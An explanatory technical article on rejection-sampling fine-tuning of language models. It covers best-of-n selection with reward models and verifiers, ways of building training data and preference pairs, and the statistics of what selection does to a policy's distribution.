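# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a reward model and partial human ranking

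## What is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and where did it come from?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a language model on the best of its own answers. The model produces several answers to each prompt, a second model scores them, and developers fine-tune the first model on the highest-scoring answers. It is part of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that responds to requests. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls it "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" for fitting models to human preferences.

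Suppose a developer has the policy, the model being trained, answer the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the Moon has phases" eight times. One candidate answer confuses phases with eclipses, several are accurate but dull, and one suggests walking around a lamp while holding a ball at arm's length. A reward model, already trained on human comparisons of answers, gives each candidate a score, such as 2.0 for the lamp and ball, 1.0 for the runner-up and −1.2 for the eclipse answer. For some prompts, people also look at the candidates and may put a few in order (a partial ranking) or fix a clumsy sentence in the winner (making it an edited response). The developer pairs the prompt with the winning answer, does the same for thousands of other prompts, and fine-tunes the policy on the pairs. If all goes well, the policy then produces answers like the lamp-and-ball one more often on the first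 attempt. This completes one round, and the next can start from the updated policy.

### Sampling and supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens as its running example. To generate an answer, a token is drawn at random according to these probabilities and added to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the policy is a distribution over answers, written π(y | x) for an answer y to a prompt x. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield different answers, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The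 method depends on this variation because it selects among several answers to the same prompt.

Supervised fine-tuning takes a prompt with a good answer and adjusts the model's parameters so that the answer becomes more probable. It does so by lowering this loss, summed over the tokens a₁, a₂, … of the answer:

loss = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

A token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. The sum covers only answer tokens. In *Llama 2*, the paper on Meta's openly released models of that name, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) set the loss on the user's prompt to zero, since an assistant has to learn to answer questions, not ask them.

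Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers, but replaces those answers with the winning candidates. In this basic form, the loss doesn't include the scores, so a candidate that won narrowly counts as much as one that won by a wide margin. Losing candidates have no effect on the loss.

### From comparisons to a score

The reward model also starts as a trained language model. Developers replace the part that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y). No one has the right numbers to train it on, so people compare answers instead. For Llama 2, annotators wrote a prompt, saw two answers and picked the better one. Meta collected over a million of these comparisons.

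The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the choices to the numbers. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The lamp-and-ball answer scored 2.0 and the runner-up 1.0. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the scores predict that 73 people in 100 would choose the lamp-and-ball answer over the runner-up. The gap between the lamp-and-ball answer and the eclipse answer is 3.2, which predicts 96 in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1, because only the gap enters the formula. The zero point can therefore be set wherever is convenient. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) sets it at the average score of the human-written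 summaries in its dataset.

Training then consists of making the observed choices probable. For each comparison the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the answer the annotator chose scores 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. The gradient with respect to the gap, meaning the chosen answer's score minus the other's, has size 1 − σ(gap). This is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so training changes the scores most when they don't match the annotator's choice.

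In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested how accurate these percentages are. For reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, the predicted rates closely matched the real ones, at least on answers like those in the training data. But a calibrated score can still be a weak guide when two answers are close in quality. The Llama 2 reward model for helpfulness picked the same answer as the annotators 80.7% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but 54.7% of the time, barely better than chance, when they had called it negligibly better or were unsure. Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy fell when both answers in a pair had high scores. This matters because rejection sampling chooses among the top few candidates, where the score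 is least reliable as an estimate of true quality, meaning what the people in charge want from an answer.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is usually compared with two other methods that can use human preference data. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly samples answers from the current policy, scores them and adjusts the policy in small steps towards the higher-scoring ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with no separate reward model in the training loop. Researchers measure how far any of these methods has moved a policy using the KL divergence, which is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one.

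### Why select answers instead of writing them

Supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers works and is simpler, but the usual argument for going further is that judging answers is easier than writing them. Patel notes that picking the best response from a group takes much less effort than typing out a good one. Touvron and colleagues focus on quality. They argue that annotators vary widely in writing skill, and that a model trained to imitate them learns from their worst answers as well as their best and cannot outperform the most skilled annotator. The same annotators can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. When the Meta team checked 180 examples by hand, they found that samples from their fine-tuned model were often as good as the annotators' answers, and they moved their annotation effort from writing to comparing.

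When answers need checking, comparing them takes only modestly less labour than writing them. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with the help of a web browser. Researching and writing a demonstration answer took a person about 15 minutes, while comparing two finished answers and their references took about 10. The evidence that comparisons can raise quality above the demonstrators' level was stronger. People preferred the best system's answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. Imitation alone should not exceed 50%, although *WebGPT* notes that it might by averaging out some of the demonstrators' errors.

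A reward model reduces the human work because people need to judge only a sample of the answers. Nakano and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 comparisons and could then score as many answers as they had the computing power to produce. Suppose a developer draws ten candidates for each of 100,000 prompts. If people did all the judging, finding the best of ten by paired comparison would take nine comparisons per prompt, or 900,000 in all. That would take 150,000 hours at ten minutes per comparison, or 15,000 hours at one minute.

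### Origins

Researchers used reward models to select answers for some years before they began to train on the selected answers in earnest. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Their main method was PPO, but they also used best-of-N rejection sampling, which draws N summaries and keeps the one that scores highest, without changing the model. This let them quickly test the effect of optimising summaries for a given measure of quality. Optimising for ROUGE, an older measure that counts word overlap with a reference summary, stopped yielding improvements sooner than optimising for the learned reward models did, and at a lower level of quality.

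A year later, *WebGPT* used best-of-n to produce the final answer. The system drew 4, 16 or 64 answers to a question and returned the one with the highest score. This required no further training but more computation for every question. People preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time.

In 2022, Anthropic used selection for a different purpose, to collect human comparisons. Bai and colleagues built a system that typically drew 16 answers and selected among them, and crowdworkers chatted with it and compared its responses. This gave the company 52,000 new helpfulness comparisons on better answers than the plain model would have produced. Anthropic still used reinforcement learning for the fine-tuning.

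In July 2023, Touvron and colleagues described "Rejection Sampling fine-tuning" in the Llama 2 paper as going "one step further" than re-ranking. The top-scoring sample for each prompt becomes the new target answer, and the model learns from it as it would from a human-written one. *RAFT* (2023), short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, had appeared that April with the same basic loop, which its conclusion describes as learning repeatedly from best-of-K policies. Touvron and colleagues credit a 2019 work by Deng and colleagues with the re-ranking and a 2020 work by Scialom and colleagues with a similar kind of fine-tuning. Meta's contribution was to use the method on a large, widely distributed chat model and to describe in unusual detail how that went.

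### The name

"Rejection sampling" is much older than language models, and the term originally had a more exact meaning. Patel traces the idea to a 1951 paper by John von Neumann. The method produces samples from a target distribution that can be evaluated but not sampled directly. It draws from an easier distribution, the proposal, and accepts each draw with a probability calculated so that the accepted draws follow the target.

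Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, carried this original procedure over to language models. Their proposal is the policy after supervised fine-tuning. Their target is the same policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to add up to one, where β is a number that expresses how little one trusts the reward model. The steps are:

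1. Draw an answer y from the proposal and a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the ratio target(y) / (M × proposal(y)), where M is the smallest constant that keeps this ratio from exceeding 1 for any answer.
3. Accept y if u is below the ratio, otherwise reject it, and go back to the first step until there are enough answers.

For this target the ratio simplifies to exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score available, which Liu and colleagues estimated from 64 sampled answers. In the Moon example, with β = 1, the procedure always accepts the lamp-and-ball answer, accepts the runner-up 37% of the time and accepts the eclipse answer 4% of the time. With β = 0.5, their default, the runner-up's chance falls to 14%. In the limit as β approaches zero, the procedure accepts only the top answer, which is best-of-n.

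The name "rejection sampling" therefore fits best-of-n only as an extreme case. Best-of-n doesn't calculate probabilities or accept answers at random, and it always keeps an answer, even when the whole batch is bad. Liu and colleagues object that it relies too heavily on the reward model and has nothing to keep the result close to the original policy. That objection seems too harsh for small n, since the chosen answer is still one that the policy produced in a few attempts.

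The term "rejection sampling" is also applied to work that doesn't fine-tune the model on the selected answers. Lambert's textbook lists *WebGPT* and Anthropic's assistant alongside Llama 2 as works built on rejection sampling, but of the three, only Llama 2 was fine-tuned this way. Elsewhere, the same chapter distinguishes best-of-n, which changes the answer the user sees but not the model, from rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which changes the model.

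### Reward model or verifier

A second method goes by the same name. In mathematics and programming, a developer can often do without a reward model, because a program called a verifier can check a candidate against a known result or run it through tests. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), published a month after Llama 2, used "rejection sampling fine-tuning" to mean training on sampled solutions that reach the correct answer. In one example, several solutions to the same problem arrive at 10, some in one step and some in two, and the model trains on all of them.

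*Self-Explore* (2024) describes the procedure. The developer samples solutions, removes near-duplicates and trains on those whose final answer matches the known one. A solution can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, but *Self-Explore* argues that a match is strong evidence of sound reasoning when the answer could be almost any number. By the same logic, a match on a yes-or-no question is weak evidence, because guessing succeeds half the time.

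Papers in this line of work shorten the name to RFT, which also stands for reinforcement fine-tuning. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) still uses RFT to mean training on a model's own correct solutions, and it tries several ways of choosing among them, including keeping them all. Keeping them all is straightforward with a verifier, which sorts candidates into passes and failures. A reward model ranks candidates without a natural cut-off, so the developer has to decide how many to keep.

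The name "rejection sampling" covers two lines of work, and accounts of its origin in language-model training differ accordingly. Patel credits two papers that both filter by correct answers, whereas Lambert starts from *WebGPT* and its reward model. Both lines use the same training step but differ in how the filter can fail. A verifier errs when a wrong solution happens to pass its check, while a reward model can err on any answer, by an unknown amount. However, a reward model can also score answers for which no one has written a test, such as an explanation of the Moon's phases for a ten-year-old.

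## How is the fine-tuning data built, step by step?

One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning turns a list of prompts into a training set, and the training set into an updated policy. The developer works through seven steps:

1. Choose the prompts.
2. Sample n candidates for each prompt from a checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of a model.
3. Discard candidates that fail simple rule-based checks, such as empty answers.
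4. Score the remaining candidates with the reward model.
5. Select candidates by their scores.
6. Remove duplicates.
7. Fine-tune on the selected answers with the supervised loss.

Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, the textbook's chapter on the method, gives a similar sequence.

### Prompts, sampling and checks

The easiest source of prompts is the set the developer used for supervised fine-tuning. The policy has already trained on an answer to each of these, and Lambert warns that reusing them all can cause some overfitting. The reward model also limits the choice, because its scores are most reliable on the kinds of prompt it was trained on, so Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) took the prompts for *RS-DPO* from datasets that had also supplied the reward model's training data.

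The candidates normally come from the current policy (on-policy data), so fine-tuning mostly shifts probability among answers the policy already gives. A stronger model can supply better candidates, but the policy then also learns from that model, so a rise in quality no longer shows that the selection worked.

The number of candidates per prompt, n, varies widely. Khaki and colleagues drew 16, Liu and colleagues drew 64, and Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, drew up to 400. A larger n gives the reward model better answers to choose from, with diminishing returns, but the compute needed to generate them grows in proportion to n. The compute for fine-tuning on the selected answer stays the same. Generation can take up most of the training time in related methods. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, found that it took about 80% of the time in PPO training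 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

If the temperature is too low, the candidates are nearly identical and there is little to select from, but if it is too high, many are broken. These three teams used temperatures between 0.7 and 1. Developers often also truncate the distribution, allowing only the k most probable tokens at each step (top-k) or the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p (top-p). Truncation makes higher temperatures usable because it removes the very unlikely tokens that ruin an answer. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) still got useful training data at a temperature of 2.0 when they sampled from only the ten most probable tokens.

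The length limit depends on the task. Khaki and colleagues capped answers at 512 tokens. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) allowed 32,768 because its models reason at length before answering. A candidate that reaches the cap is cut off mid-sentence. Discarding such candidates biases the training set towards prompts with short answers, while keeping them risks teaching the policy to stop abruptly.

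Rule-based checks first remove obvious failures so that the developer doesn't have to score them. Lee and Liang dropped responses with incomplete reasoning or no final answer, and Zhang and colleagues dropped empty responses and one-line stubs.

Duplicates matter mainly when the developer keeps several answers per prompt, because an answer that appears five times counts five times in the loss. Finally, the developer chooses which model to fine-tune. In Lambert's version, it is the checkpoint that produced the candidates. The developer can instead return to the base model, which only continues text, and train it on everything collected so far. Continuing from the checkpoint takes less compute, but any unwanted behavior learned in earlier rounds carries over. Restarting should clear that behavior from the parameters, though not from the data, and it requires repeating the original supervised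 fine-tuning.

### Selecting within a prompt or across prompts

Suppose three prompts have four scored candidates each. The table shows which scores survive under three selection rules.

| Prompt | Scores | Best per prompt | Best three overall | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.8 |
| B | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.5 |
| C | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3 | none | none |

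Keeping the best answer per prompt and keeping the best three answers overall both give three training examples, but the overall rule takes two from prompt A and none from prompt C. C may be the hard prompt, where the policy most needs training, so applying the overall rule round after round could train the policy mostly on what it already does well. But the best answer to C may still be bad, and the per-prompt rule trains on it anyway.

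The case for selecting overall assumes that a 0.8 on prompt A marks a better answer than a 0.3 on prompt C, which a reward model trained on comparisons doesn't guarantee. Its training uses only the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Each prompt's scores can therefore include a constant offset that the human comparisons cannot determine. For example, adding 0.7 to all four scores for C would change no predicted preference between those answers, but it would raise C's best answer to 1.0, the highest score in the table.

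In practice one network produces all the scores, and similar prompts probably get similar offsets, so comparing scores across prompts has some meaning. But scores can differ greatly between prompts. Xiao and colleagues plotted the scores that Skywork, an openly available reward model, gave to 400 answers to each of two random prompts. The averages were 11.6 and 4.3, with standard deviations of 3.7 and 5.4. If the scores follow the fitted normal curves, an average answer to the first prompt outscores about nine in ten answers to the second. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the policy answered the first prompt better or the gap is an offset.

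One remedy is to standardise scores within each prompt, by subtracting the prompt's average and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, C's best answer then scores 1.41, ahead of A's at 1.15 and B's at 1.07, so the three highest-scoring answers overall are also the best for each prompt. However, standardising inflates small differences. Before standardising, C's best answer leads the next by 0.1, so on the Bradley-Terry scale people would prefer it barely more than half the time.

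Liu and colleagues instead sampled one answer per prompt from the policy as a baseline and scored every other answer by its log-odds of beating that baseline. A score of 0 therefore always means "as good as the baseline", although the baseline may be unusually good or bad.

### Thresholds and random acceptance

Thresholding keeps every candidate that scores above a set value. This sets a minimum quality, but the size of the training set varies, and prompts whose scores run higher overall are more likely to stay in it. Liu and colleagues compared RAFT, which keeps the best answer per prompt, with one round of ReST, a 2023 method that uses a threshold. On summaries of Reddit posts, an LLM judge preferred the RAFT model's output to the human-written summary 54% of the time, against 34% for ReST. They set the threshold at 0.7 on scores rescaled to 0–1, and a different threshold might have done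 better.

Statistical rejection sampling avoids offsets because its acceptance probability, exp((r − r_max)/β), compares a candidate only with the best answer to the same prompt. With β = 0.1, A's four candidates pass with probabilities of 100%, 37%, 0.2% and 0.1%, while C's pass with 100%, 37%, 37% and 14% because their scores are closer together. With a very large β, nearly every candidate passes, and the accepted candidates are close to an ordinary sample from the policy.

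In their full method, RSO (statistical rejection sampling optimisation), Liu and colleagues repeated this until 8 of the 64 candidates for each prompt had passed. They removed each accepted candidate from the pool and recalculated r_max as they went. Of the β values they tried (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), 0.5 gave the best results, but they measured those results with the same reward model that had selected the data.

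They then sorted the eight selected candidates into pairs, had the reward model pick the better answer in each, and trained the policy on the pairs. An LLM judge preferred the trained policy's summaries to the human-written ones 71.9% of the time. Without the selection step, the rate was 68.5% with eight candidates and 68.8% with all 64.

### Building preference pairs

Best-of-n discards every losing candidate. A developer can instead use one of them as the rejected answer in a preference pair, typically for DPO, but must then choose which loser to pair with which winner.

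Khaki and colleagues considered every possible pair among their 16 candidates, 120 in all, and kept a pair if

σ((rᵢ − rⱼ)/τ) > η

With τ = 1, the left side is the Bradley-Terry probability that a person would prefer answer i, so a threshold of η = 0.85 requires a score gap of at least 1.73 points. Offsets cancel here too, but the spread of the scores still affects which pairs qualify. In the example, with τ = 0.3 and η = 0.8, prompt A yields four pairs, B yields one and C yields none.

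Lowering the threshold η from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the number of pairs from 12,795 to 63,938 for the same 10,300 prompts. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the trained models scored 5.44 at η = 0.90, 5.49 at 0.85 and 5.36 at 0.80. Pairing the best candidate with the worst gave 5.34, and pairing it with a random other candidate gave 5.07. When Khaki and colleagues cut their own data to 10,300 pairs, one per prompt on average, the score was 5.37. Their small lead over pairing the best with the worst seems to come mostly from having more pairs.

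*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson et al., 2024) also paired the best of 64 candidates with the worst, but used the pairs to retrain the reward model instead of the policy. Since the reward model is then learning from its own labels, they have to be more accurate than its typical judgement, and choosing the two extremes helps. A reward model trained on half of the human comparisons of Reddit summaries agreed with people on 70.9% of new pairs. Adding pairs made by sampling just two summaries and having the model label them lowered this to 70.2%, while adding best-and-worst pairs raised it to 72.5%.

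Pace and colleagues also show that if the model's preference probabilities are never wrong by more than ε, then as the number of samples grows, the best-and-worst pair has the right label with probability at least 1 − 2ε. One ε covers the error on the selected pair, and the other covers the error on the pair that is truly furthest apart. This limit on the error is a strong assumption, because searching a large pool for extreme scores also tends to find the answers on which the model is most wrong. They saw no sign of this problem with up to 64 samples.

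The worst candidate is a poor choice of rejected answer for training a policy. Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 answers per prompt, calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores, and selected seven answers: the best, the worst, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They trained four models with DPO on each of the 21 possible pairings. The table gives win rates, in per cent, for the pairings in which the chosen answer was the best of the 200. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which an LLM judge compares two models' answers, with a correction for length.

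| Rejected answer | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B instruct | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| μ − 2σ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| μ − σ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| μ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| μ + σ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| μ + 2σ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

The answer near μ − 2σ was the best rejected answer for all four models, beating the worst answer by 0.7 to 5 points. For Llama-3-8B instruct, however, answers from μ − 2σ up to the average did about equally well. The clearest result is that the rejected answer should be much worse than the chosen one. Pairs that used the worst answer gave the lowest training loss but not the best models, and Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may also be so obviously bad that the policy learns little from avoiding it.

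This also explains why drawing more samples can hurt results. As n grows, the best answer improves, but the worst one becomes more extreme. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend pairing the best of all n with the worst of just five. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although if scores were normally distributed, it would average only about 1.2σ below the mean. With 400 samples, this pairing still brought Llama-3-8B instruct to 49.1%, compared with 42.0% when using the best and worst of all 400.

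*Ada-RS* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies random acceptance to pairs. A pair with score gap Δ passes with probability exp((Δ − Δ_max)/β), so pairs with the widest gap always pass and those with narrower gaps sometimes do. The score comes from a rule rather than a learned reward model. The rule rewards a correct call to a software tool and subtracts a penalty for long reasoning. After training on the selected pairs with the usual DPO loss, the model made the right call 64% of the time. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss raised this to 89%.

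### Large and small pools of candidates

Selection can be stricter when the developer can discard more candidates and still have enough to train on. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) examined this for coding agents that write whole software projects from a specification. The evaluator is an LLM judge that can run code. It turns the specification into a checklist, tests the project against it and gives an overall score. To check the evaluator, the team compared its scores with the results of existing unit tests on 104 tasks, with up to four attempts at each.

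An evaluator can reject many good candidates from a large pool without doing much harm, as long as few bad ones get through. Rejecting good candidates also does harm when the pool is small, because a handful of excellent examples is not enough to train on. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the evaluator, a threshold of 8 kept 139 attempts with an average unit-test score of 0.615, while a threshold of 10 raised the average to 0.721 but kept only 30.

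An evaluator that is better at picking the best attempt can still be worse at filtering attempts by score. Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best attempt at a task 67.3% of the time, compared with 54.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the attempts that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored at 8 or above were slightly better on average (0.611) than those Qwen 3.7 Plus scored that high (0.595). A developer who plans to filter with a threshold should therefore test the evaluator with a threshold.

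Lee and Liang found the same trade-off in trained models. They had Qwen3-4B check its own solutions in three ways, repeating each check up to five times, and kept only the solutions that passed every time. At the strictest setting, a solution had to pass 15 checks. A correct solution with an independent 95% chance of passing each check would pass all 15 only 46% of the time. Strict checking could leave too little to train on if there were few candidates per question. But with eight candidates, the strictest setting gave the best results in mathematics, 10 points above the original model on the 2026 AIME, a school mathematics competition.

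### The random-selection control

A model may improve after rejection-sampling fine-tuning for reasons other than how the training examples were selected. The basic control is to fine-tune another copy of the model on randomly selected candidates, with the same number of examples and the same training settings. Lambert's companion code does this for grade-school mathematics problems. It includes separate random controls for the best-per-prompt and best-overall rules, because the best-overall rule changes the mix of prompts as well as the answers. If the reward-selected run doesn't beat its control, either the reward model or the candidates gave no useful signal on those problems.

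Training on unselected answers can produce large gains by itself. Zhang and colleagues sampled one answer to each of about 10,000 programming problems and fine-tuned on the answers without checking whether they were correct. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming-contest problems, and the other five models they tried also improved. Changing the original model's temperature raised its score to at most 43.5%.

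Their explanation is that some positions in a program allow only one correct token, while others allow several good approaches, and that training on truncated samples reduces mistakes at the first kind and preserves the model's variety at the second. If a developer had added a reward model to this recipe and compared only scores before and after training, they might have credited the reward model with 13 points that didn't depend on it.

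Training on unselected answers doesn't always help. When Lee and Liang trained Qwen3-4B on its own unfiltered programming solutions, the model got worse. The two teams used different models and sampling settings, so a developer has to run the control to learn its result.

The Qwen Team compared training on random and filtered attempts, using candidates from a stronger in-house model. Before training, Qwen 3.6 Turbo scored 11.4 on their coding-agent test. It scored 21.6 after training on 9,139 random attempts and 23.5 after training on the same number of attempts that the evaluator had passed. Random attempts therefore raised the score by 10.2 points, and selection added another 1.9. Training for longer on all 19,050 unfiltered attempts scored higher, at 24.8. In this case, filtering helped less than roughly doubling the data, so the evaluator would be useful mainly where candidates are scarce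 or training time is limited.

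## What does keeping the best of n samples do to a model?

Keeping the best of n samples makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely, by amounts that depend only on n and on how each answer ranks. A developer can therefore calculate the effect of selection before training. Fine-tuning on the selected answers reproduces this effect only roughly, and repeated rounds compound both it and the errors.

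### How selection changes the distribution

For a given prompt, let F(s) be the probability that a single candidate scores s or less. The best of n candidates scores s or less only if all n do. Since the candidates are drawn independently, this happens with probability F(s)ⁿ. For example, the chance that the best of ten scores no higher than the policy's median answer is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

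The sample that the reward model scores highest out of n also outscores a fresh sample from the same policy with probability n/(n + 1). All n + 1 answers come from the same policy, so each is equally likely to score highest, and the fresh sample does so with probability 1/(n + 1). With n = 10, the best sample outscores the fresh one 91% of the time. People may prefer it less often than that.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write the new probability of an individual answer as

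πₙ(y) = n × F(r(y))ⁿ⁻¹ × π(y)

where F(r(y)) is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than y. With n = 10, the very best answer becomes ten times as probable, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.9 times as probable, and the median answer falls to about a fiftieth of its old probability. Answers above the 77th percentile gain and the rest lose. No answer can become more than n times as probable.

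Because the formula uses only ranks, doubling every score or adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt has no effect. Best-of-n also does more to avoid bad answers than to favour excellent ones. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) shows that it maximises the average of log F minus a KL penalty with a weight of 1/(n − 1). Replacing an answer at the 1st percentile with a median one raises log F by 3.9, while replacing a median answer with the best raises it by 0.7.

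### How far the policy moves

The KL divergence from the old policy is the average, over the winners, of the logarithm of the factor n × Fⁿ⁻¹. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log F. For the best of n draws, log F averages −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The table gives this value for several n, along with the win rate and the winner's expected score if the scores follow a normal distribution.

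| n | Win rate against a fresh sample | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's expected score (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 30 | 96.8% | 2.43 | 2.04 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3.62 | 2.51 |

The best sample's score rises slowly as n grows. Going from 10 samples to 30 adds half a standard deviation, and going from 30 to 100 adds another half, so each additional half a standard deviation takes about three times as many samples.

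The KL formula is exact only if the policy never produces the same answer twice and no two answers tie. Many papers treated it as exact for language models too, until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally probable answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n picks the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Since that answer's probability can at most double, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 1.40 at n = 10. The win rate of n/(n + 1) is also an upper bound. In the two-answer example, the actual win rate levels off at 75%, because the fresh sample is the same good answer half the time and a tie counts as half a win.

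The formula is close to exact for long answers. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 30 and δ at one in a million, that is less than 0.002 nats. On prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where the same few answers keep coming back, the estimate is already much too high at n = 20. Since the formula never underestimates the divergence, plotting reward against it doesn't make best-of-n look better than it is.

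Best-of-n achieves nearly the highest win rate possible for a given KL divergence from the original model. Gui and colleagues derived the optimal policy and found that best-of-n trails it by less than one percentage point, with the largest gap at n = 2. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty usually targets a different distribution, the original policy multiplied by exp(r/β), which is also the target of statistical rejection sampling. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n approximates this distribution with a 1/β that grows roughly as the square root of log n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a temperature to the choice among the n candidates, which gives developers finer control over the strength of selection than changing n does.

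### Coverage

Selection can't choose an answer the policy didn't sample. If an answer has probability p, it appears at least once among n candidates with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the policy suggests the lamp and ball for the Moon question 2% of the time. The suggestion appears among 30 candidates 45% of the time. A developer who wants a 95% chance of seeing it needs 149 candidates. If its probability is 0.1%, 30 candidates include it 3% of the time.

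Increasing n can therefore stop helping and then start helping again. Beirami and colleagues describe a case with five possible answers, the best of which has a probability of one in 10,000. The KL divergence levels off early, once best-of-n usually returns the second-best answer, and starts to rise again only when n reaches about 10,000. A developer who tried n = 10, 100 and 1,000 would wrongly conclude that more samples wouldn't help.

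Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure this limit formally. They ask how often a hypothetical better policy would give an answer that is at least M times as probable under that policy as under the current one. Suppose this happens 30% of the time for M = 100. Best-of-30 can multiply the probability of those answers by at most 30, so it will produce them less than a third as often as the better policy does. Raising n helps, but Sriraman and Block also show that n needs tuning, because with too many candidates, errors in the score start to determine which one is chosen.

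All of this concerns a single prompt, but fine-tuning uses many. If 100,000 prompts each have a 3% chance of yielding an answer with a good physical demonstration, about 3,000 of the selected answers may contain one. A model trained on them might start suggesting demonstrations for the other prompts too. This kind of generalisation could in principle make the fine-tuned model better than best-of-n on some prompts, but it could equally spread a bad habit.

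### Imitating the best-of-n distribution

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is meant to make a single sample from the model as good as the best of n. Researchers call this distilling best-of-n into the policy. In theory, a flexible enough model trained on unlimited winners would achieve this, because the supervised loss is lowest when the policy equals πₙ, the distribution of the winners.

In practice, the policy typically sees one winner per prompt and must learn a whole distribution from it. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the best of eight answers in dialogue and summarisation, and saw "only marginal improvement" over the starting model. Amini, Vieira and colleagues had a GPT-2 model write positive film reviews in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), and found that fine-tuning on winners could not combine high reward with a small KL divergence.

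Part of the trouble is that the loss heavily penalises a policy that rarely produces winning answers, but only lightly penalises one that produces winners along with some bad answers. This is because minimising the loss is the same as minimising the forward KL divergence from πₙ to the policy, which averages over the winners. Suppose πₙ gives bad answers a probability of one in a million and the policy still gives them 10%. The forward KL is only 0.11 nats, while the backward KL, which averages over the policy's own answers, is 1.06 nats.

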